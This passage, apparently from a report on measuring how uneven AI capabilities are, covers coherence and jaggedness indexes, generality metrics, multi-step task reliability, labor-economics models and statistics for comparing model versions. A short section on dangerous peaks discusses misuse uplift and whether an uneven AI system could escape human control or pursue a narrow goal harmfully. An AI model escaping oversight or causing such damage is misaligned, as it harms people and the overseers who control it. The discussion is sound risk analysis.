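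| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the 57% given earlier.)

The low coherence scores come mostly from zeros. GPT-4 scored zero in four areas and GPT-5 in one, long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the size of that constant. If the constant were 10,000 times larger, it would still be no more than 1% of full marks, but the geometric mean would be about 40%. Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%, which adds three points to the arithmetic mean but lifts the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

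The coherence score therefore drops sharply when a system is very weak in even one area. A system that scored 100% in nine areas and zero in the tenth would average 90% but have a coherence score of about 38%, slightly below a system that scored 40% in every area. Ranking the first system lower makes sense only if lacking that one ability makes the system much worse at most of what it does.

As support, Fourati points out that the coherence scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it uses a different test for each model, and a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the test.

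Each area score is itself an average of narrower abilities, so it can also hide zeros. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% with a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. Its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. But dividing abilities more finely is likely to reveal more zeros, so a strict average also depends on how finely the researchers divide the abilities.

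Fourati then applied the method to 17 rows of the table Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, which got a coherence score of 67%. On those rows, GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, by 58.2 to 56.5, but loses on the harmonic mean, by 10.8 to 16.8. Two rows account for most of the reversal:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex (very hard mathematics) | 1.0% | 1.6% |
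| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a computer screen) | 3.5% | 36.2% |

The 0.6-point gap on the mathematics test affects the harmonic means more than the 33-point gap on the screen test. A strict average of raw percentages can therefore make a hard test look like a weak area, unless the tests share a common standard.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use human performance as that standard. Their jaggedness index takes three steps:

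1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, z, is the model's distance above or below the average person, measured in standard deviations.
2. Clip z at a limit C. If C is 3, any value above 3 becomes 3 and any value below −3 becomes −3.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped values across all tasks. This is the index, J.

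In symbols, with z̄′ for the mean of the clipped values and N for the number of tasks:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

J = √[ Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² / N ]

J is zero if a model is equally far above, or equally far below, the human average on every task. It measures only how even the scores are, so a uniformly bad model gets a perfect result. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the model's floor as well.

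They illustrate the index with two tasks, contest mathematics (AIME 2025) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

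With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker area, than on mathematics.

Part of that fall was hard to avoid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum mathematics z-score of 2.50, so almost any large improvement had to come from the puzzles. The maximum puzzle z-score is 1.57, so a model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have an index of 0.47, even though it would have no weakness measurable by either test. As benchmarks saturate, the index increasingly reflects their maximum z-scores.

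### The effect of clipping

Morris and colleagues clip the scores because a model may be so far beyond people on one task that this task would swamp all the others. On a task that nobody can do, z could even be infinite. But clipping can reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose a model starts three standard deviations above people on one task and one below on another, then improves on both:

| | Before | After |
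|---|---|---|
| Task 1, z | 3 | 6 |
| Task 2, z | −1 | 0 |
| Index with C = 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation without clipping | 2 | 3 |

The index reports a smoother model, while the distance between its best and worst areas has grown from four standard deviations to six.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to a C of about 2.3 or 3.1. At 3.1, the index in this example would still fall, from 2 to 1.55. Clipping does little harm if nobody cares how far a model exceeds the best people. But they also want the index to give early warning of dangerous peaks, such as in finding software vulnerabilities, and for that the growth from 3 to 6 is what matters. Publishing the unclipped profile next to the index would show that growth.

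### Which people and which tasks

The human mathematics scores in the Gemini example come from people who took a selective contest, while the human puzzle scores come from a broader group. Most adults would solve few of the contest problems, if any. If the two Gemini models were compared with adults in general, both would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. The index would still fall from the older model to the newer one, but Gemini 3 Pro would look almost as uneven as its predecessor does in the original example.

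Individual people are also uneven across tasks, but the baseline averages over many people, which smooths out their strengths and weaknesses. If human test scores correlate at about 0.5, as they usually do, a typical person's index on a long list of tasks would be roughly √(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. A system with an index of zero would therefore be far more even than a typical person.

The task list matters at least as much. If a model has a z of 2 on its strong tasks and −1 on its weak ones, the index depends on the share f of weak tasks:

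J = 3 × √(f × (1 − f))

- Half the tasks weak: 1.5
- One in ten weak: 0.9
- One in a hundred weak: 0.3

The weak area is equally bad in all three cases. A developer could lower the index by adding tasks that the model does well.

Morris and colleagues consider three sources for the list: mental abilities, job skills and usage records. Job skills are easier for customers to interpret than mental abilities, but a full list of them can be huge. The European Union's has about 14,000 entries.

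An organization's mix of tasks can differ from all of these. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economics paper, models this and finds that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. In the five-task example, if a customer spends 60% of its time on task 5 and 10% on each of the others, Model B's weighted average is 51 and Model A's is 60. An arithmetic average is enough to expose the weak area here, as long as the weights match the customer's work.

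### Consistency up to a given difficulty

Measures of spread across tasks assume that the tasks are about equally hard. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) shows how this assumption can mislead. In its example, two systems attempt six tasks, and both average 0.625. The first looks more general because it gets a similar score on every task (a variance of 0.016), while the second fails two tasks completely (a variance of 0.203).

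Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses that judgment. The second system does well on easy questions, but its success rate drops sharply as questions get harder. The first fails some questions at every level of difficulty, including all the questions from one subject, even the easy ones. Its similar scores across tasks hid this gap because each task mixed questions from several subjects.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a system general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low. Let ψ(h) be its success rate on questions of difficulty h. Then:

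- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the success curve
- M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard questions
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1 / S

Three invented systems have the same capability on a difficulty scale from 0 to 8:

| Pattern of success | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 4, nothing above | 4 | 0 | infinite |
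| Half the questions at every level | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Nothing up to 4, everything above | 4 | 5.7 | 0.18 |

High generality makes a system predictable, because anyone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system will manage it. If two systems both have perfect generality, the more capable one dominates the other, meaning it can do everything the other can.

In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were designed for and failed easy ones with a different pattern. Across the paper's experiments with people, animals and machines, more capable systems were rarely less general, so a system doesn't have to specialize to be capable.

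The measure's weakness is that it depends on how difficulty is defined. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, one definition gave a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality, and another gave 0.11. For language models, an obvious option is to define a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. But Nguyen and Fithian found that models reliably pass some software tasks and reliably fail others that take humans the same time, which implies low generality on that scale. Defining difficulty by what AI models tend to fail would make the same models look more general, and would hide any weakness they all share.

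### The 2025 case for measuring generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They say intelligence tests assume that one real underlying trait explains performance and that a fixed set of tasks can represent it. Measuring how widely and reliably a model works requires neither assumption. They also report that models' results on ARC-AGI, often treated as an intelligence test, follow a different pattern from users' preferences on the LMArena leaderboard.

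Dhar and colleagues object to averages because two models can have the same mean even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. Readers can use a curve of success against difficulty to predict what happens when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes, but they cannot do this with the mean. This is a good reason to publish the curve. However, Dhar and colleagues also define a model's generality as its expected performance across tasks, which is an average and has the same fault.

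Their formula for spread causes another problem. They cite the 2021 measure but calculate how far successes lie from their own average difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the model succeeds. This formula gives a spread of about 2.3 to a system that succeeds on every task up to difficulty 4, and about 6.5 to one that succeeds on every task up to difficulty 8. The second system can do everything the first can and more, yet it counts as less general. The formula also gives the same spread to a system that succeeds only on difficulties 0 to 4 and one that succeeds only on difficulties 4 to 8. The 2021 formula avoids both mistakes, so it is the better choice.

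### Whether profiles are becoming more even

No published series of jaggedness indexes yet covers many tasks and several generations of models. Morris and colleagues left such estimates to future research, and in May 2026 *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* still described the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage.

In a rough comparison of the AGI scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, whether the profile became more even depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the ten area scores, each out of 10, rose from 2.7 to 3.1, which indicates a slightly more uneven profile. It rose because several areas climbed to 9 or 10 while memory storage stayed at zero. But Fourati's coherence score more than tripled, mainly because three of GPT-4's four zeros disappeared.

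The longest record, in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), compares developers' best models from March 2024 to September 2026. It uses ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The paper removes the effects of each model's overall strength and each category's general level, leaving the model's relative strengths in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. These differences in relative strength first grew and then shrank, so developers' models have recently become less specialized.

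Catching up seems to be part of the reason. When a developer trailed the best rival by 10 more points in a category, its next release tended to gain 4.8 more points there. This pattern appeared in 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Some differences have lasted, though. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. If each quarter were a separate coin toss, about 0.1 combinations would be expected to do so, although such runs are more likely when a model stays on top for several quarters. For example, Cohere's models were consistently strong in creative writing and Anthropic's were consistently weak in the English category.

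This is good evidence that developers' profiles have become more alike in ordinary chat, but much weaker evidence that AI has become less jagged by human standards. Removing each category's general level also removes any weakness that all the models share, and the eight categories do not include vision, long projects or memory.

Weak areas can also shift from one subject to another without shrinking. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models. The scores were strongly correlated (0.72), but DeepSeek went from being relatively strong in science to relatively strong in coding.

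Comparisons with people still find large gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. That finding dates from early in the year, before the large jump on the Remote Labor Index, but in November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its coding agents' performance in AI research as still uneven. Hong reported the same month that six models missed Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index.

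## When the weakest skill matters and when the strongest does

How much a weak area matters depends on how the parts of a job fit together. If a mistake in one part spoils only that part, an ordinary average describes the result fairly well. If every part has to succeed, the outcome depends mostly on the weakest one. If someone needs only one skill from a model, its other scores are irrelevant.

### A chain of ten steps

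Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed. An AI system succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 30% of the time on the other, so its average is 92%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the job is:

0.99⁹ × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

Suppose a task has ten steps, nine that a system does well and one that it completes only 30% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise the chance of completing all ten only to 30%, while raising the weak step to 60% would double that chance to 55%. The geometric mean of the steps' success rates is the right average here, because raising it to the tenth power gives the chance of completing the whole task.

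The picture changes if a person who succeeds 99% of the time takes over the weakest step. The table compares the uneven system with an even one that has the same average:

| | AI does all ten steps | A person does one step |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven: nine steps at 99%, one at 30% | 27% | 90% |
| Even: every step at 92% | 43% | 47% |

The system with even skills works better alone, but the one with uneven skills works far better with a person's help, because the person can repair one bad step but not ten slightly unreliable ones.

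A weak step often does less damage in real jobs. If somebody can tell when it has failed, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time, raising the uneven system's overall success rate to 60%. Failures at different steps may also fall on the same difficult jobs, so more of the other jobs succeed. Without retries or help, though, the overall rate can't exceed the weakest step's 30%.

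### The work left for people

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. The name comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 economic model, in which one poorly done task lowers the value of everything else. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the rest more carefully.

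In a simple version, a worker divides ten hours equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The value of the job is the product of the two qualities, 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does the first task with a quality of only 3, the worker can spend all ten hours on the second, and the value rises to 3 × 10 = 30, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure scores, which add up an occupation's tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

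The effect on employment is a separate question. If each of the ten steps takes an hour, a worker who does them all completes four jobs in a 40-hour week, and one who does only the step AI is weak at completes 40. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work may expand, because better and cheaper service attracts customers, or the occupation may need fewer people. Employment can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same average exposure to AI.

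The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence in which AI can run several neighboring steps as one block. A firm may give AI a step that people do better because it sits in the middle of a block. Consistent with this, the paper's data show that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. Covering the same share of tasks can therefore be worth more when those tasks are next to each other than when human work separates them.

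*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) adds that the effect of better AI on wages depends on whether people and AI can combine partial solutions. Suppose every problem has a technical side and a client side, each with a difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1. AI can handle technical difficulty up to 0.9 and client difficulty up to 0.3, while a person can handle 0.4 and 0.8. If AI can do the technical side and the person the client side, together they solve 72% of problems (0.9 × 0.8). If one of them has to solve both sides of a problem alone, they solve only 47% between them.

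If AI's client skill then rises from 0.3 to 0.6, a pair that can combine its work still solves 72%, but AI alone solves 54% instead of 27%. The person adds 18 percentage points instead of 45, and labor income falls in the model. If people and AI can only exchange complete solutions, the same improvement can raise labor income, provided AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong area. Uneven AI therefore complements workers most reliably when the work can be split.

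### The consultant experiment

Splitting the work also requires knowing which part AI does badly. In a paper released in September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals could tell, and introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the irregular boundary of what AI can do. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group first did a task that measured their ordinary performance. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

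One of the two kinds of assignment was to develop and market a new product, which involved analysis, persuasive writing and generating ideas. On this work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that graders rated about 32% higher. Those who scored in the lower half on the initial test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

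The other was a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and details in the interview notes pointed to another. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the details in the notes.

| Group | Correct answers on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with prompt introduction | 60% |

The share of wrong answers rose from 15.5% to 29.4% with GPT-4, and to 40% among those who also received the introduction. Most of the consultants could solve the case themselves, but many of those with GPT-4 trusted its analysis. In terms of the ten-step example, a person was available to do the weak step but let the AI do it.

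The study, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, is strong evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at a task. But a single case cannot show how often this happens, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites two other experiments, on professional writing and customer support, that also found average gains. Neither repeated the comparison with a task beyond the model's ability, so the gains have broader support than the losses.

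### Gans's model of hidden weak areas

Gans treats the problem the consultants faced as one of missing information: users know roughly how good a system is on average but cannot see where it is unreliable. The model places all tasks along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task x between known points a and b, its expected squared error is:

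error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long. The average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance a walker covers, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A walker who considers anything over 6 meters unsafe is right to stay off, even though the plain average is below that limit.

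If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the gap a user encounters is on average twice as long as the typical gap. Users would therefore face an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) measured by a benchmark that tests every gap equally. Someone who cannot see the gaps should rely on the system only if they can tolerate an error of at least 1/(3λ).

Gans represents a better model as one with more known points, and this has several consequences:

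- No task gets worse and the average error falls, but the relative unevenness stays the same. Doubling the density of the bridge's supports gives spans of 1 and 4 meters, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones.
- Improvement can be worthless to a user until it passes a threshold. With a tolerance of 0.25 and a λ of 1, the error is 0.33 and the user stays away. Raising λ by 30% leaves the error just above 0.25 and changes nothing, while raising it by 50% makes the system worth using on every task.
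- A user who can see the gaps benefits at any level of quality, by using the system only near known points. Learning where those are is slow when the tasks are very varied.
- Spacing the same number of points evenly would halve the error users experience. As average quality rises, closing the remaining gaps becomes more valuable relative to adding points everywhere.

The prediction that unevenness persists follows largely from the assumption that progress adds points at random. Developers often work on known weaknesses, which should make real systems more even than the model implies. The model also spreads users' tasks evenly along the line, but people may mostly use AI for tasks it does well. Gans's later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, drops this second assumption and recommends that developers publish results by task category so that customers can apply their own weights.

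### Bottlenecks

Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the consultant experiment, argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025) that "a system is only as functional as its worst components." In one example, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical research. It did about 12 years of traditional work in two days and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet an expert still had to deal with them.

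Mollick's other bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. AI may find promising drugs ten times as fast, but clinical trials still have to recruit patients and follow them over time, which would take just as long if AI scored higher in every area.

A bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. AI models could summarize a book well enough for a presentation long before they could make good slides, because they had to build the slides with code. When Google's image generator became good enough to draw whole slides, older skills such as summarizing became useful for presentations too. Claude Fable 5.2's jump on the Remote Labor Index may be similar, given its strength in 3D design and animation.

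By contrast, the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that unevenness will stop mattering once AI's weakest areas are above human level. Mollick replies that some weaknesses, especially the lack of lasting memory, may be hard to remove, and that people will still be needed for parts of the work as long as those weaknesses remain. They disagree about how fast AI's weakest areas will improve, which can't be determined from an average score.

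Short tasks can have bottlenecks as well. In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour on software tasks, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. It gave three reasons:

- Software horizons do not carry over to other fields. A similar calculation based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.
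- Much real work needs success rates of 95% or more, not 50%.
- Tasks come bundled with context. To answer an email about a job, AI has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what people said.

A calendar is easy to share, but supplying the rest of the context might mean recording everyday conversations, which would raise privacy problems. Dividing work into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the difficulty, because each piece then needs context from the others. It also adds steps that can fail. If each of 60 one-minute steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 60 will succeed only 55% of the time. Horizons have grown a great deal, but a longer horizon does not by itself give a model the missing context.

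### Dangerous peaks and the general floor

For misuse, the strongest skill can matter most, because the person misusing the model can supply the others. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and an attacker succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first nine but only 2% of the time at the last. The plan would succeed about 2% of the time. A model that performs the last step 90% of the time would raise that to about 82%, even if it could do none of the other nine. Such a model would have a low average score across the ten steps, so the average would not show this danger.

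AI companies therefore use their safety frameworks to look for exceptional abilities in particular areas, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Morris and colleagues warn that a sudden advance in finding software vulnerabilities could expose power grids or banks to attack before anyone had strengthened their defenses. A model that is very good at coding but poor at coming up with ideas could also speed up AI research, if programming is what slows researchers down.

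An AI system that carries out a long plan by itself must be good at every skill the plan requires, because nobody else will make up for its weaknesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven skills may therefore pose less risk of escaping human control, because it depends on people where it is weak. But weak skills can also be dangerous. A system that is excellent at coding and poor at understanding its situation might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage.

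They also propose that a rising floor could be an early sign of new peaks, because broad competence makes it easier to develop specialized skills. They offer no data for this hypothesis, but the training experiments make it plausible, since learning one skill often helped with some others. Floors and peaks could both rise over time without one predicting the other, so testing the hypothesis would require checking whether models with higher floors later develop more peaks than other models of the same date.

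### Whether smoother AI would replace workers suddenly

Morris and colleagues also hypothesize that a jagged system leaves people valuable work in its weak areas, while a smoother one may have little effect on employment until it becomes better value than workers for the whole job. Employers might then replace workers quickly and in large numbers.

The ten-step job shows how this could happen. If an even system improves from 80% to 99% on every step, its chance of completing the job climbs from 11% to 90%:

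| Success on each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Economic theory offers some support for this idea. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) finds that demand for human work rises while machines do only some steps of a complex task, then falls once they can do all of them. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly.

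Other considerations suggest a slower change. Ide and Talamàs show that smoothness may raise labor income if people and AI cannot combine partial solutions. People may also want to stay involved in work that AI could do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a dataset in which about 46% of tasks have a "green light" for automation and a similarly large share are in categories where some human involvement is preferable. Employers also adopt new systems at different times and face different costs, which would spread out the effects of even a sharp change in what AI can do. Nobody has yet directly compared the employment effects of smooth and jagged systems, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real-world effects.

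## Checking whether a new model improved on every task

An employer who relies on a model for one task needs to know whether the next version does that task worse. Taken literally, "better at everything" means that the new model would beat the old one on every task if testers could ask unlimited questions. Real tests have a limited number of questions, so the worse model can score higher by chance.

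### Standard errors

A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if testers drew a fresh set of similar questions. For questions with right or wrong answers:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 61% to 79%. If two models each have a standard error of 4.6 points and answered different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.6²), or 6.5 points.

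*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing standard errors next to benchmark scores and gives an example with two invented models. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher than Galleon on a coding test with only 164 questions and 2.7 points higher on a multilingual mathematics test. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a third test, which has 5,000 questions. Although Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

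The multilingual test's 2,500 questions are 250 problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the test contains less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller's formula for the standard error includes the extra variation that comes from such clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the formula tripled the standard error for one Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

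Repeated attempts at one task need the same care, because they are not separate questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models attempted 66 tasks 10 or 15 times each. The simple formula gives about the same figure for 660 to 990 separate questions. That standard error is reasonable for how a model would do on the same 66 tasks again, but for similar tasks in general, the standard error could be as high as 6 points.

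### Giving both models the same questions

Testers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. In this invented example, the old model scores 67% and the new one 72%:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 57 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 18 |

The 75 questions on which the models had the same result cancel out. The new model's lead comes from the other 25, which it won by 15 to 10. The standard error of the lead is roughly √25 / 100, or 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 for separate questions. The general formula is:

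SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. It is usually positive because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so Miller calls the gain in precision "free".

Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Unlimited attempts would only lower that to about 6.6 points, because 198 questions are still a small sample of all the questions testers could have asked.

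Detecting small differences therefore requires long tests. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions under favorable assumptions. Many tests of AI agents are much shorter. OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, has 108 tasks, and the engineering test FrontierSWE v2 has 34. The four-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon on RiemannBench, mentioned earlier, would be statistically significant only if the test had at least about 600 questions, assuming the two models disagreed on a quarter of them.

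### Twenty tests of a better model

Suppose a new model is truly 5 points better than the old one on each of 20 independent tests. Each test has 100 questions, and both models score near 70%. The table shows what testers would find if each model answered a separate sample of questions, and if both answered the same questions.

| | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each difference | 6.5 points | 5.0 points |
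| Chance that a test shows a loss | 22% | 16% |
| Expected number of losses | about 4 | about 3 |
| Chance of a gain on all 20 | 0.7% | 3% |

With separate questions, the true gain is only 0.77 standard errors, so the new model has a 78% chance of scoring higher on any one test. Its chance of scoring higher on all 20 is 0.78²⁰, or 0.7%. A customer who saw four lower scores in the release table might conclude that the model had become worse at four things, although it had improved at all of them. To have a 50% chance of scoring higher on all 20, the new model would need to be about 12 points better on every test.

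A new model can also score higher on every test despite having become worse at one of the tasks. If it were really 15 points better on 19 of the tests and 2 points worse on the other, it would still score higher on all 20 about 30% of the time. Higher scores on all 20 are strong evidence that the model improved on average, since an unchanged model would achieve them about once in a million attempts, but they don't reliably show that it improved on every task.

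### The intersection-union test

The intersection-union test is a standard statistical method for checking whether something is true in every case. Testers start by assuming that at least one task did not improve. They then check each task separately and conclude that the model improved on all of them only if every task shows a statistically significant gain.

Testing 20 tasks usually requires a stricter threshold on each one, because more tests make a false alarm more likely. The intersection-union test can keep the usual 5% threshold because it requires all 20 tasks to pass. If one task has not improved, it has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that all 20 pass is also at most 5%.

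Even if a model improved on every task, the tests will often miss at least one of the gains. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gain. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, the chance of detecting every gain is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for 20 tasks and about 1 in 38,000 for 100 tasks. The chance is higher if the tests tend to detect or miss gains together.

More questions can solve the problem, at a price:

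n = (1.645 + z)² × v / d²

In this formula, d is the true gain and v is the variance of the difference on a single question, which is about 0.25 if the models disagree on a quarter of the questions. The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold, and z depends on the desired power. For 90% power on one task with a 5-point gain, z is 1.28 and n is about 860 questions. For a 90% chance that all 20 tasks pass, z rises to 2.56 and each task needs about 1,770 questions, or more than 35,000 in total.

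The number of questions needed depends mostly on the smallest gain. Detecting a 1-point gain with 90% power takes about 21,000 questions, 25 times as many as a 5-point gain. If the old model already answers every question in a task correctly, no new model can improve on that score, so the claim that the new model improved on every task is false.

### Claims that developers can realistically test

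Developers could instead estimate the share of tasks that improved. A simple count of higher scores understates this share when most tasks improved. In the 20-test example, the count would average about 78% when the true share is 100%. A better method removes the noise from the spread of the gains:

true variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the measured gains average 5 points with a standard deviation of 8.2, and each has a standard error of 6.5, the variance of the true gains is 8.2² − 6.5², or about 25. Their standard deviation is therefore about 5 points. If the true gains follow a bell curve, about 84% of tasks improved, whereas counting the tasks with positive measured gains would suggest about 73%.

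The same figures give a low percentile of the gains, which shows how large the losses are. The 10th percentile is 5 − 1.28 × 5, or −1.4, so the new model lost at least 1.4 points on the worst tenth of tasks. These estimates are rough with only 20 tests. The true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 2 to 7 points, which would put the share of improved tasks between about 76% and 99%. The estimates also apply to a wider set of tasks only if the tests are a fair sample of it.

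A developer could also set a limit on acceptable losses, such as 3 points, and test whether every task stays within it. Drug researchers use this approach to check that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. If the true gain on a task is 5 points, it is 8 points better than the limit, so the test needs about 330 questions for 90% power instead of 860. A task with no change in score can also pass, but needs about 2,400 questions. Because every task still has to pass, a set of 20 tasks needs roughly twice as many questions per task for 90% power overall.

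For a customer with one critical task, the loss limit is the most useful of the three measures, because the other two allow a large loss on that task. The developer has to choose the limit before seeing the results and should base it, like a pass mark, on how the customer will use the model.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known report of a model getting worse. The paper compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tests. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In another, they had to count the "happy numbers", which are defined by a simple arithmetic rule, in a given range.

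| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4's 33-point fall on prime numbers is about 17 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Random variation between runs was also small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June.

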